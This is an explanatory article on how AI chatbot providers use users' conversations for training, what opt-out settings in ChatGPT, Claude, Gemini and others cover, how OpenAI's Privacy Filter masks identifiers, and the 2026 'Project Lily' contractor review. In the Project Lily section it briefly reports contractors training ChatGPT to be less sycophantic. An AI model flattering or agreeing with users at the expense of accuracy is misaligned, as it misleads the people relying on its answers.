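# How AI chatbots are trained on their users' conversations, and what opt-out settings change

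## How a chatbot is trained, and where user conversations enter

An AI chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini is an app built around a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. The company that runs the chatbot, called the provider, keeps a conversation log of each chat, containing the messages, uploaded files, answers, ratings and some technical details. The provider can use these logs to train later models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on their users' chats by default. The effect of opting out depends on which of several ways the provider would otherwise have used the chat.

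Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for a query (a short piece of code that retrieves data from a database) to show total sales. The chatbot writes one that adds up sales per day. The owner replies "no, I meant per month", gets a correct query and clicks the thumbs-up button. The click is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose. The correction is implicit feedback. The owner only wanted the right query, but anyone reading the log can infer that the first one was wrong.

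### Pretraining and post-training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and code that uses them to turn input text into output text. Developers train the model by adjusting these numbers in two broad stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model's parameters start out random. Software feeds the model passages of text, and at each point the model predicts the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses for the next word are largely random. Much later, it predicts "right", "around" or "back".

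Most of the text comes from the public web, along with computer code and material from other companies. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 32 to 33 trillion tokens for its V4 models, more than twice as many as for V3, according to *Data Story* (2026), an analysis by the data vendor Kili Technology.

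This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. It might well respond to the shop owner's request by adding two more questions of the same kind, because one question often follows another on a web forum. In an October 2024 explainer, OpenAI describes the base model as capable of solving problems but not yet user-friendly. Post-training uses three main methods to turn it into an assistant.

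Supervised fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of prompts, each paired with a good answer. People or stronger models write the answers, and the model being trained learns to reproduce them.

Preference training starts with someone comparing two answers to the same prompt and recording which is better. The answers and that choice form a preference pair. Developers commonly use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Other methods train the chatbot directly on the pairs.

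In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a database query, the check could simply be running the query and looking at the totals. OpenAI says it uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

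Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's first family of models trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. If each prompt with its answers takes a thousand tokens, the total is under 80 million tokens, roughly five orders of magnitude less than in Llama 3's pretraining. This training still changed the models' behaviour a great deal. Graders preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

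Post-training has very likely grown since 2022, but the proportions still help show how much a single chat could matter. The shop owner's exchange would be a negligible part of 15 trillion tokens of web text, but a noticeable part of the evidence about what people want in a set of 33,000 ranked prompts.

### What one chat can become

A provider that has the log of the sales query could use it in at least six ways.

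| Use | What the provider takes from the chat | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The whole exchange, as one document | Trains the model to predict each next token, wrong query included |
| Answer to imitate | The request and the monthly query | Trains the model to give that query when it meets that request |
| Preference pair | The request and both queries | Trains a reward model to score the monthly query above the daily one |
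| Prompt for reinforcement learning | The request alone | Has the model write new queries and scores those |
| Test case | The request, with the monthly query as the key | Checks a finished model against it; no parameters change |
| Safety-classifier data | The messages, with the label "harmless" | Trains a separate filter to let such requests through |

Both answers in a preference pair should, by definition, respond to the same prompt, but the chatbot wrote the second query after seeing the correction. A developer can add the correction to the request, so that it reads "total sales per month", and compare the two queries against the revised request. If the developer leaves the original wording, the pair trains the model to assume that people who ask for total sales want them by month, though many do not.

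When the request serves as a prompt for reinforcement learning, the thumbs up is not used, because the model writes new answers and those get new scores. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for this step came with no human judgements. Test cases have to stay out of the training data, or the test measures how well the model recalls them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore divided their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training set and the test set.

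A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that sorts messages into harmful and harmless, so training it requires examples of both. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists chats flagged for safety review as a separate category, which the company may use to train models for its Safeguards team. According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, the company may use the same material at more than one training stage, and again for later versions of the model.

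### Training and memory

The second query came out right because the app sends the model the conversation so far with each new message, so the input included the words "no, I meant per month". The model's parameters did not change between the two queries, so training played no part in the correction.

Memory features extend this from one chat to the next. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes two forms: "saved memories", which the user has asked ChatGPT to keep, and "chat history", which draws on past conversations. Suppose the app stores a note that the shop owner likes sales figures by month. The following week, it sends the model that note along with the owner's new request, and the model gives monthly totals straight away. The model itself hasn't learned the preference, although it looks that way to the owner. A stranger who types the same request into the same model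 still gets daily totals, and so does the owner after deleting the note.

Training changes the model's parameters, which changes the answers everyone gets. The changes reach users when the provider releases the retrained model, which can be soon after the data is collected. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates some of the training data to as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on sale in the European Union. It does not specify whether this late data included chats.

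People easily confuse memory with training, and the settings menu does not always help, because the two have separate controls. In ChatGPT, turning off one does not turn off the other. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that conversations in Temporary Chat, a mode the user selects for a single conversation, neither create memories nor train models.

### What providers disclose about the stage

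The most systematic disclosures about which of the six uses actually happen come from the European Union, whose AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must state whether they trained on data from users' interactions with their services, including their AI models.

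Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Muse Spark, both confirm training on user interactions with the model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists chats with its Gemini apps as a source. OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra gives "No" for training on interactions with the model but "Yes" for interactions with other products, including ChatGPT, which is how most people use OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may mean that the model had no public users before its release, so any chats came from its predecessors.

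OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only hint at which stages of training use people's chats. Google describes its pretraining data as web documents, code, images, audio and video, and its post-training data as instructions, reinforcement-learning data and human preferences. Chats would fit more naturally in the post-training list, but Google does not place them there. Anthropic mentions prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning but does not say whose they are. Its general notice allows it to use personal data from any of its sources, including user chats, at any stage, from pretraining to safety tools and tests. OpenAI writes that different types of information "may be used" at different stages.

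DeepSeek is more specific. In its V4 model card, it says its researchers produce the question-and-answer pairs for what it calls optimization training, "with a small portion potentially based on user input". This suggests that user input enters during post-training, although "small" and "potentially" leave it unclear how much is used, or whether any is.

Providers also have to report only whether they used a source, not how much of it, and nobody audits their answers, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. A company that trained on a thousand chats gives the same answer as one that trained on a billion. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group, gives the summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. These grades cover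 the whole documents, not only the entries on user data. A user who reads all of this learns that chats are used in training, but almost nothing about how they are used.

### Why providers want real conversations

Developers train on users' conversations partly because they want more text. King and colleagues note that developers have already scraped much of the English-language web, which gives them a motive to turn to their own customers. Unlike web pages, chats also record what people ask an assistant to do, in their own words.

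InstructGPT provides the clearest evidence that this matters. Ouyang and colleagues sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers and found that 45.6% asked the model to generate text and 11.2% to brainstorm, while only 3.5% asked for classification, a common task in academic test collections. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared the results with their own supervised model, which had learned from prompts written by customers and hired labellers. Graders preferred the FLAN version's answers to the supervised model's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 version's only 26.8%. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, which is reasonable if the aim is to serve them, but the result shows only that the supervised model fit their requests better, not that it was better in general.

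Real conversations also show where a model fails. Someone paid to write a practice prompt about sales figures will probably specify which figures they want. The shop owner left out the time period, as people often do, and the correction shows exactly where the chatbot guessed wrong.

Providers have substitutes for real chats. OpenAI reports that it also trained GPT-6 Astra on text generated by its earlier models and on examples of office work that it created with experienced professionals. None of the disclosures shows how much real chats add to these.

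### From customers' prompts to the first off switches

Hired labellers wrote the first prompts because OpenAI had too few real instructions from customers, who seldom typed them into the original GPT-3 because it followed them poorly. The company then put an early InstructGPT model on its Playground, a web page for trying out models, and collected what people typed. Users repeatedly saw a notice that their data might be used to train further models. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts per user, filtered the training prompts for personal information, and excluded all data sent by customers' finished products through the API, OpenAI's interface for developers.

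ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought the arrangement to the general public. Early in 2023 OpenAI changed its API policy so that it would no longer train on developers' data unless they agreed, but it still trained on consumer chats by default. ChatGPT first gave users a setting to opt out on 25 April 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* explains that opting out also turned off chat history, so conversations kept out of training did not appear in the sidebar. OpenAI would still keep these chats for 30 days to check for abuse. It also promised a business subscription that would follow the API policy.

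Users could also opt out of training and keep their chat history, but only through a separate request process that "you had to hunt" for, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*. In late April 2024, OpenAI let users do this through an ordinary setting.

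## Which conversations are eligible: default settings and what switching them off covers

A chat is eligible for training when the provider's terms and the user's settings both allow it. The provider may still filter out an eligible chat or never use it. It has promised not to train on ineligible chats, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check, so users have to rely on the settings and terms.

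### The defaults

Chats on personal accounts are usually eligible for training by default. King and colleagues found this at all six developers they studied (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They assessed each company's privacy policies using a coding scheme they based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. Some of the six kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats in training. The policies often lacked essential information. The researchers wrote "appear" because they had only the companies' documents, not the training data.

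A year later, in late September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) said that most major chatbots were still trained on users' conversations by default.

Opt-out settings have different names and sit in different menus across chatbots. The table's ChatGPT row follows OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The other rows rely on user guides, which are less dependable than a company's own terms and go out of date when menus change. The Claude row uses The Washington Post's *Your AI chatbot keeps a file on you*; the rows for Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok use The Slow AI newsletter's *Your Data Are Training AI, and Silence Counted as Yes*; and the Meta AI row uses Nerdschalk's *How to Stop AI Chatbots From Training on Your Data*.

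| Chatbot | Training on by default? | How to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Settings, Data controls, or file a request in OpenAI's privacy portal |
| Claude | Yes | Turn off "Help improve Claude" under Settings, Privacy |
| Gemini | Yes | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| Copilot | Yes | Turn off the training setting |
| Grok on X | Yes | Untick the Grok training box under Privacy and safety |
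| Meta AI | Yes | No simple switch; users in the EU and UK have more scope to object |

Accounts of Claude's default setting differ. The Washington Post reports that Anthropic asks permission before training on a user's chats. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) describes a policy, in place since August 2025, under which Anthropic trains on chats unless the user opts out. Both can be right if Anthropic shows users the choice with training already switched on.

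Opting out can also affect how long a provider keeps a chat. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training, instead of the usual 30 days, according to the University of Michigan. The 30 days presumably run from when a user deletes a chat, since The Washington Post found that Claude keeps a copy of every conversation and offers no scheduled deletion. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default. It can keep chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, The Slow AI reports. Gemini's switch controls both storage and training. ChatGPT separates the two, and users who opt out of training keep their full chat history.

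A study by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American digital rights group, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI did not clearly link to their opt-out forms from their homepages or privacy policies (*AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers*, 2026). The study looked at opting out of the sale and sharing of personal data rather than training, but opt-outs from training may be just as hard to find.

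### Business accounts

Business accounts usually have training off by default. OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or on data that developers send through its API, unless the organisation opts in. The default depends on whether the account belongs to a person or an organisation, not on whether it is paid. Plus and Pro are paid plans, and training is on by default in both. If the shop owner pasted the same request for a sales query into a personal Plus account and a company workspace, only the Plus chat would be eligible by default.

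The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) objects that customers with lawyers and purchasing departments get the safer default, while individuals have to find the opt-out setting themselves.

Organisations that do want to share data can choose how much. For example, the owner of an API account can let staff send feedback from the Playground. When someone clicks thumbs down and agrees to share, OpenAI receives the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files. A separate setting, off by default, lets the owner share data from evaluations and fine-tuning for all projects or only some.

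### What the main ChatGPT switch controls

ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting applies across web and mobile when a person is signed in to their account. ChatGPT also works without an account, but then the choice is saved only in the browser where the person made it. For example, opting out on an office computer without signing in doesn't affect chats on a phone at home.

Several products and features have their own controls:

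- Voice mode has a separate setting for sharing data for training.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the main switch for ordinary tasks. A second setting, "Include environments", decides whether OpenAI may also train on additional context from the user's coding environment. Neither the main switch nor a request in the privacy portal changes it.
- In March 2026, Sora, OpenAI's video generator, also had its own switch. OpenAI said then that a portal request would cover Sora but that the switch in ChatGPT would not.

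Either of the two ways to opt out of training was enough for ChatGPT chats, but because of the Sora rule, someone who also made videos was better off using the portal.

OpenAI also makes an exception for some security work. Its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak Blue, support work it considers more sensitive. OpenAI may use content from Daybreak sessions on personal accounts to improve its models even when the main switch is off. It says this is to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. The switch still applies to everything the person does outside those sessions.

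Archiving a chat removes it from the main chat list but does not change whether it can be used for training. Turning off memory does not stop training either. Turning off training does not delete or hide anything.

### Chats from before the opt-out

An opt-out applies to future conversations. OpenAI promises that once a user opts out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models", but it makes no such promise about earlier ones.

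In its confirmation e-mail for portal requests, which Beebom reproduced, OpenAI calls the request "forward looking" and says it does not apply to content already "disassociated from your account". Disassociation is part of de-identification, in which a provider removes names and other identifiers from a text and cuts its link to the account. After that, OpenAI may have no practical way to find a particular person's chats when they opt out.

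It is unclear whether the opt-out covers older chats that are still linked to the account. The e-mail excludes only disassociated content from the opt-out, which could mean that these chats are covered, but the help page mentions protection only for new conversations, which suggests that they are not. It is also unclear whether the opt-out covers new messages in an old conversation, such as a message sent in August to a thread begun in May.

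Deleting old chats keeps them out of future training more reliably than only turning off the switch, and the sooner a user deletes them, the better. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and unlinked them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. Neither deleting chats nor turning off the switch changes a model already trained on them.

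### Chats sent with a rating

If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. This is the exception users are most likely to trigger by accident.

OpenAI has a reason to take more than the rating, since a rating means little without the request and the answer. But a rating makes the whole conversation eligible, not only the rated exchange. Suppose the shop owner, having opted out, pastes in a list of customers and asks for help with a letter. Later in the same thread, the owner asks for the sales query, writes "no, I meant per month" and clicks thumbs up. That click makes both the correction and the customer list eligible. In the Playground, by contrast, a business user who gives feedback on an answer shares the conversation only up to that answer.

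OpenAI's help centre states this rule in its answers about opting out, but the version of the same explanation on the company's policy site, which OpenAI updated in March 2026, leaves it out. Someone who read only the policy page would learn that opting out protects new conversations, but would see no warning about the buttons under each answer.

Anthropic's privacy policy makes a similar exception for material that users report through its feedback tools. On either service, the safest course for someone who has opted out is to rate no answers, or only those in short chats that contain nothing private.

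### Safety checks, legal holds and teenagers' accounts

Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors may still look at a user's chats after the user opts out of training. OpenAI lists four reasons for such access: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Opting out removes only the last of these. The company says it limits access to people who need it and logs each instance. It also advises users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review or use.

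Even after a user opts out, Anthropic can still use chats flagged by its safety checks for training, to improve its detection of harmful content. Users have no direct control over which chats are flagged, and Anthropic's systems can flag harmless ones by mistake.

A court can order a company to keep chats beyond its usual retention period. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in The New York Times's copyright case. The order covered chats that people had already deleted and expected to be gone within 30 days. The requirement to keep new chats ended in September 2025. OpenAI also says on its help page that recent legal developments may affect how long it keeps data from some services. Such an order keeps a chat in storage but does not by itself make it eligible for training.

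On some accounts, someone other than the user controls the training setting. A parent or guardian who has linked a teenager's ChatGPT account to their own may manage whether OpenAI can train on the teenager's conversations, and the teenager may then be unable to change the setting. A teenager who wants to opt out may therefore need a parent's or guardian's help.

### Temporary chats

Users can opt a single conversation out of training by using a temporary chat. The conversation also stays out of memory and the chat history, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

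When starting a temporary chat in ChatGPT, the user chooses whether to personalise it. A personalised temporary chat can use existing memories and instructions but creates no new ones. For example, a shop owner whose stored preferences include monthly sales figures could get monthly totals at the first attempt, without adding anything to the training data.

A temporary chat is excluded from training only while it remains temporary. If the user saves it, it becomes a regular chat, which is eligible for training if the account's training setting is on.

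### One user's year

The effect of these rules depends on the order of events. Suppose the shop owner opens a personal ChatGPT account in January, leaves the settings alone until July 1, then turns off "Improve the model for everyone". In September, the owner asks for the sales query, corrects it and clicks thumbs up.

| Month | What the owner does | May OpenAI train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Has ordinary chats with the switch on | Yes; the later opt-out does not clearly protect them |
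| 4 | Has one temporary chat and does not save it | No |
| 7 | Turns the switch off and starts new chats | No |
| 8 | Adds a message to a thread begun in month 5 | Unclear from OpenAI's terms |
| 9 | Asks for the sales query, corrects it and clicks thumbs up | Yes, the whole conversation |
| 9 | Has other chats without rating them | No |
| 10 to 12 | Starts new chats without rating them | No |

If the owner starts 20 ordinary chats a month, or 240 over the year, the 120 from before the switch was turned off halfway through may be used for training. So may the one rated chat from the second half, which brings the total to 121, just over half. Had the owner turned the switch off on the first day, only the rated chat would be eligible. The delay therefore makes far more chats eligible than the rating does, but the rating could matter more if that chat contains the customer list.

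In September 2026, some users reported that their switch had come back on after they turned it off. The table applies only if the switch stays off.

### The dispute of September 2026

When the argument came, some mathematicians were already asking what OpenAI did with their chats. One of them, Andreas Thom, works on non-sofic groups, a subject in abstract algebra in which OpenAI had just announced a result. Thom and colleagues had discussed their work with ChatGPT before the announcement. According to *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge, Thom was struck by the company's detailed knowledge of methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising way to reach the answer.

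Thom asked two OpenAI researchers whether the chats could have been in the training data. Thom said their reply dealt only with direct access to the chats. OpenAI had said of another result, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, that its researchers and agents used no specific user's data, but that it could not entirely rule out that de-identified data from its products had helped improve its models. This doesn't show that a model learned anything from Thom's chats, but it does show why a researcher with unpublished ideas might care whether the training setting is on.

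On 9 September, the developer Edoardo Contente posted a widely shared complaint about OpenAI's two ways to opt out, the switch in the app and the request in the privacy portal. According to The AI Downside, Contente argued that the design made it seem as though OpenAI could still train on the data of someone who had used only the switch. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false". Sottiaux wrote that these were "just two independent ways to opt-out" and that the company respected the choice wherever a user made it. OpenAI's documentation also states that either one is enough.

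OpenAI has the stronger argument on the narrow question. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents* shows that the portal request is older than the switch in its present form, which helps explain why there are two routes. Contente's confusion was still reasonable. A user who finds a second form headed "do not train on my content" will naturally wonder what the switch doesn't cover, and in March the two routes had in fact differed for Sora.

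The other complaint is more serious and harder to judge. A user on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote that OpenAI kept re-enabling the training setting. The user reported turning it off, noting when, and later finding it on again. Another user reported turning it off the week before and finding it on that morning, and a third noticed the change after resubscribing and updating the app. Several people, notably in the EU, replied that theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee wrote in the thread that the company took "painstaking care" over privacy but did not explain the reports.

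These are recollections from people who chose to post, relayed by a small website with an unnamed author. They cannot show how common the problem is, since most people whose switch stayed off had no reason to post. The AI Downside found no evidence that OpenAI was turning the setting back on deliberately, and suggested that some updates, account changes or lapsed subscriptions might reset it.

OpenAI's rules suggest some more innocent explanations. A person who opted out without signing in would find the switch on in another browser. Someone might also have turned off the voice setting and later looked at the main one. If the portal and the app's switch are independent, a person who used only the portal might still see the switch on, even though the opt-out was in force. But none of these explains a case where a person turned off the main switch while signed in and later found it on in the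 same account, which would be a fault whatever the cause, even if it happened only occasionally.

Such a fault would be a problem for users because opting out again does not clearly protect the chats in between. If the shop owner's switch had come back on at the start of October and the owner had not noticed until the end of November, another 40 chats would have become eligible, for a total of 161 out of 240.

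OpenAI could settle individual cases by showing users a dated record of every change to the setting. Until it does, a request through the portal, the second route that caused the confusion, is a useful backup. According to Sottiaux, a portal request counts on its own, so it should still hold if the switch in the app comes back on.

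## From stored chat to training example: filtering, de-identification and human readers

Before training on eligible chats, a provider has to select them from a very large store, separate them from users' accounts, mask personal details in the text and discard any that aren't useful. People or other models may then grade the answers. Providers publicly describe only parts of this process. The table follows the shop owner's sales query through these steps, drawing mainly on OpenAI's help pages and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

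| Step | What happens to the sales-query chat | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The provider picks it from the eligible chats, or never uses it | Partly documented: Google and OpenAI send only some chats to reviewers, but do not explain how they choose |
| Separation from the account | The owner's account details come off the record | Documented at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
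| Removal of identifiers | Software masks names, phone numbers and similar details in the messages | Documented at OpenAI |
| Removal of unusable chats | Software discards duplicates, spam and exchanges too short to teach anything | Mostly inferred |
| Grading | A person or a model judges the answers | Documented for people, inferred for models |
| Storage | The provider keeps the result for later training | Documented, but OpenAI gives no fixed limit |

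Users cannot estimate how likely a given chat is to reach a reviewer, because the sampling rules are secret. A provider that wanted to fix its model's mistakes might well favour chats in which something went wrong. The sales query, with its correction, would then be more likely to be reviewed than an exchange that went smoothly, but this is a guess based on what would make sense for a provider.

OpenAI filters hate speech, adult content and spam out of the public web text it collects. It also removes duplicates from its training data to make the model less likely to repeat a passage. This evidence comes from the treatment of web pages, but chats very likely go through something similar, since thousands of conversations that contain only "hi" and a greeting in reply would add little.

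De-identification covers two of the steps in the table, and both are necessary. If OpenAI only removed the link to the user's account, a letter pasted into the chat could still contain a name and phone number. Masking those details alone would leave the chat linked to the account.

### How Privacy Filter works

To find identifiers in text, OpenAI uses a version of Privacy Filter, a small model it also released for anyone to download. According to its April model card (OpenAI, 2026), the model has 1.5 billion parameters, of which only 50 million are active for any one token. It can run on a laptop.

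Privacy Filter labels every token in a text, whereas a chatbot predicts the next token. OpenAI took a language model it had pretrained, replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that assigns labels, and trained the result on public and artificial texts with the private details marked. OpenAI also changed the model to use the words on both sides of each token, because the clue that a number is a phone number may come after it.

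The labels cover eight kinds of private detail: people's names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web or IP addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each kind has four labels, three for the beginning, middle and end of a detail and one for a detail that is a single token long. Ordinary text has its own label, bringing the total to 33.

Suppose the owner writes "email Priya Nair about the invoice", and each word is one token. The model should label "Priya" as the beginning of a name, "Nair" as the end of one, and the other words as ordinary text. It calculates a probability for each label at each token. Choosing the most likely label for each token separately could mark the end of a name that never began, so a final step finds the best valid sequence of labels. Other software then replaces the name with a placeholder. Developers can adjust the final step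 to catch more personal details, but more harmless text is then masked too.

The filter is supposed to use context to separate private details from public ones, so that it masks a customer's name but keeps a well-known author's. But it sometimes masks too much. In the example in OpenAI's announcement, an e-mail about a product launch, it masks the correspondents' names and contact details, but also the launch date, which does not identify anyone. The same mistake in a conversation about monthly sales could remove the dates that a model needs to learn from it.

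### What the filter misses

Recall, the usual measure of a filter's thoroughness, is the share of private text that it finds. Precision is the share of the text it masks that was private. On PII-Masking-300k, a large multilingual collection of artificial texts, Privacy Filter had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 94.0%. OpenAI then corrected errors in the collection's labels, which raised precision to 96.8% but left recall almost unchanged.

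A filter with a small miss rate still lets many identifiers through when the number of chats is large. If a provider processes a million chats with an average of three identifiers each, a filter that finds 98% of identifiers will miss 60,000 of the 3 million.

OpenAI's model card also reports harder tests, with much lower recall. The last column of the table repeats the sum for each of them.

| Text in the test | Recall | Missed out of 3 million |
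|---|---|---|
| Artificial texts in several languages | 98.0% | 60,000 |
| English sentences with a clue before the detail, such as "my home landline number" | 86.3% | 411,000 |
| Legal and medical questions | 79.5% | 615,000 |
| English sentences with the clue after the detail | 70.5% | 885,000 |
| Details with their digits spelled out as words | 67.4% | 978,000 |
| Details alone, with no clue | 58.4% | 1,248,000 |

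Real chats mix all of these, so none of the rows is a forecast. The calculation also treats recall as the share of identifiers caught, but OpenAI counted tokens. A filter that masks most of an address but leaves the house number visible to the reader still scores fairly well by that count.

At 98% recall, about 59,000 of the million chats would keep at least one identifier if misses were spread evenly. But misses probably cluster, because a filter that fails to recognise an unusual name once may fail each time it appears. Fewer chats would then be affected, but those would reveal more.

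The filter has trouble with text like the customer list the shop owner pasted in, because a list often consists of bare names and numbers. In the test without clues, recall was 88.5% for names but only 31.8% for phone numbers and 21.4% for addresses. Even with a clue in front, the filter found just 41.4% of the address text.

OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon names, initials, regional naming conventions and passwords in unfamiliar formats. It is more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data, so it protects some groups of people less well than others. Its recall also varied by language in a test on artificial texts in 13 further languages, from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese.

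The filter also has trouble detecting details whose meaning depends on something said much earlier. In one of OpenAI's examples, a person says that "marigold" will mean their electricity account number, and much later gives the number under that name. The filter caught a smaller share of such details as the distance between the two passages grew.

Outside tests support this. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of software that hides information about race in legal case files, found that Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the sampled cases. The share of names it missed could be much lower, since one miss was enough for a case to count. But if the filter caught 98% of names and its misses were independent, a case would have to contain about 54 names to reach that failure rate. Either the files contained many names or the filter did worse on them than on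 the artificial texts. The researchers were comparing Privacy Filter with their own tool, which they had improved using some of the same cases, so the comparison favours theirs.

*RedactionBench* (2026) found that Privacy Filter's average score was 0.62 on code but 0.23 on logs, the automatic records of a program's activity. Programmers often paste logs into a chatbot when something breaks.

All these figures are for the public version of the filter. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, which could do considerably better. When OpenAI fine-tuned the public version on a tenth of the training examples in the collection of legal and medical questions, recall on that kind of text rose from 79.5% to 96.0%. Neither the model card nor the announcement gives results for the internal version on ChatGPT conversations.

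### Why a chat without names can still identify its author

Even a perfect filter would leave clues, because facts that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. Suppose a chat reveals that a person owns a bicycle shop in a town of 50,000 people and moved it to new premises last spring. If one person in 500 there owns a shop, there are 100 candidates. If one shop in 20 sells bicycles, five remain, and if only one of those moved last spring, a neighbour could quickly work out who it is. The filter's eight categories cover none of these facts, except perhaps the date of the move.

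Specialised work can also reveal who wrote a conversation after names are removed. If Andreas Thom's name were removed from a conversation about non-sofic groups, the mathematics would remain, and few people in the world could have written it.

OpenAI designed the filter to leave much of this context in place. According to the model card, the training was meant to prioritise personal identifiers and often to preserve details only weakly linked to a person. This makes sense because a chat without its business, place and problem would hardly be worth training on. But the filtered text is not anonymised, which would require that nobody could reasonably connect it to its author. OpenAI warns developers not to treat the filter as an anonymisation tool.

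De-identification can also prevent users from having a chat deleted, even though a reader who recognises a detail in it, such as a bicycle shop, can still tell who wrote it.

### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026, the news site 404 Media revealed how OpenAI uses human review, in which employees or contractors read and grade conversations. Its article, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), drew on leaked internal documents and real users' prompts. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT prompts and criticise the chatbot's answers. The contractors did not see usernames, but the material could include whole conversations, some with sensitive personal information. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea a contractor might be analysing their conversations.

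Miranda (2026), in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*, describes the task, which followed guidelines written by OpenAI. The reviewer first read the user's prompt and wrote a short summary of what the person seemed to want. The reviewer then read four answers to that prompt, marked at least three passages in each, and explained what was good or bad about them, for a total of at least 12 comments per prompt. The reviewer also scored each answer from one (unusable) to seven (could hardly be better).

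To write the summary, the reviewer has to decide what the user meant before judging any answer. For the shop owner's first message, a reviewer might write "wants a query for total sales" and give daily and monthly versions the same score. A reviewer who could see the rest of the conversation would know that the owner wanted monthly totals. ChatGPT normally gives a user one answer at a time, so it presumably wrote most of the four answers for the reviewers. Developers can use such scores to train a reward model.

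The guidelines show some of the style OpenAI wanted. For example, they treated heavy use of emojis as a fault where it did not suit the context. ChatGPT was supposed to sound natural without suggesting that it had personal experiences, so an answer that began "when I ran my own shop" would presumably have lost marks. Cox also reports that contractors were training the chatbot to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A paid reviewer can be more useful for this than the user, who may enjoy the flattery and click thumbs up.

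Reviewers could also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, writes that the summary sometimes showed what the person had previously used ChatGPT for and where they might live. This makes hiding usernames less protective. A reviewer who opened the sales query might learn from the summary that the user sold bicycles in a particular town, although the query mentioned neither. The user might have thought carefully about what to put in that chat without realising that reviewers could also see details from their other chats.

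OpenAI replied that it runs conversations through Privacy Filter before reviewers see them, and acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through. 404 Media also asked where the company told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page.

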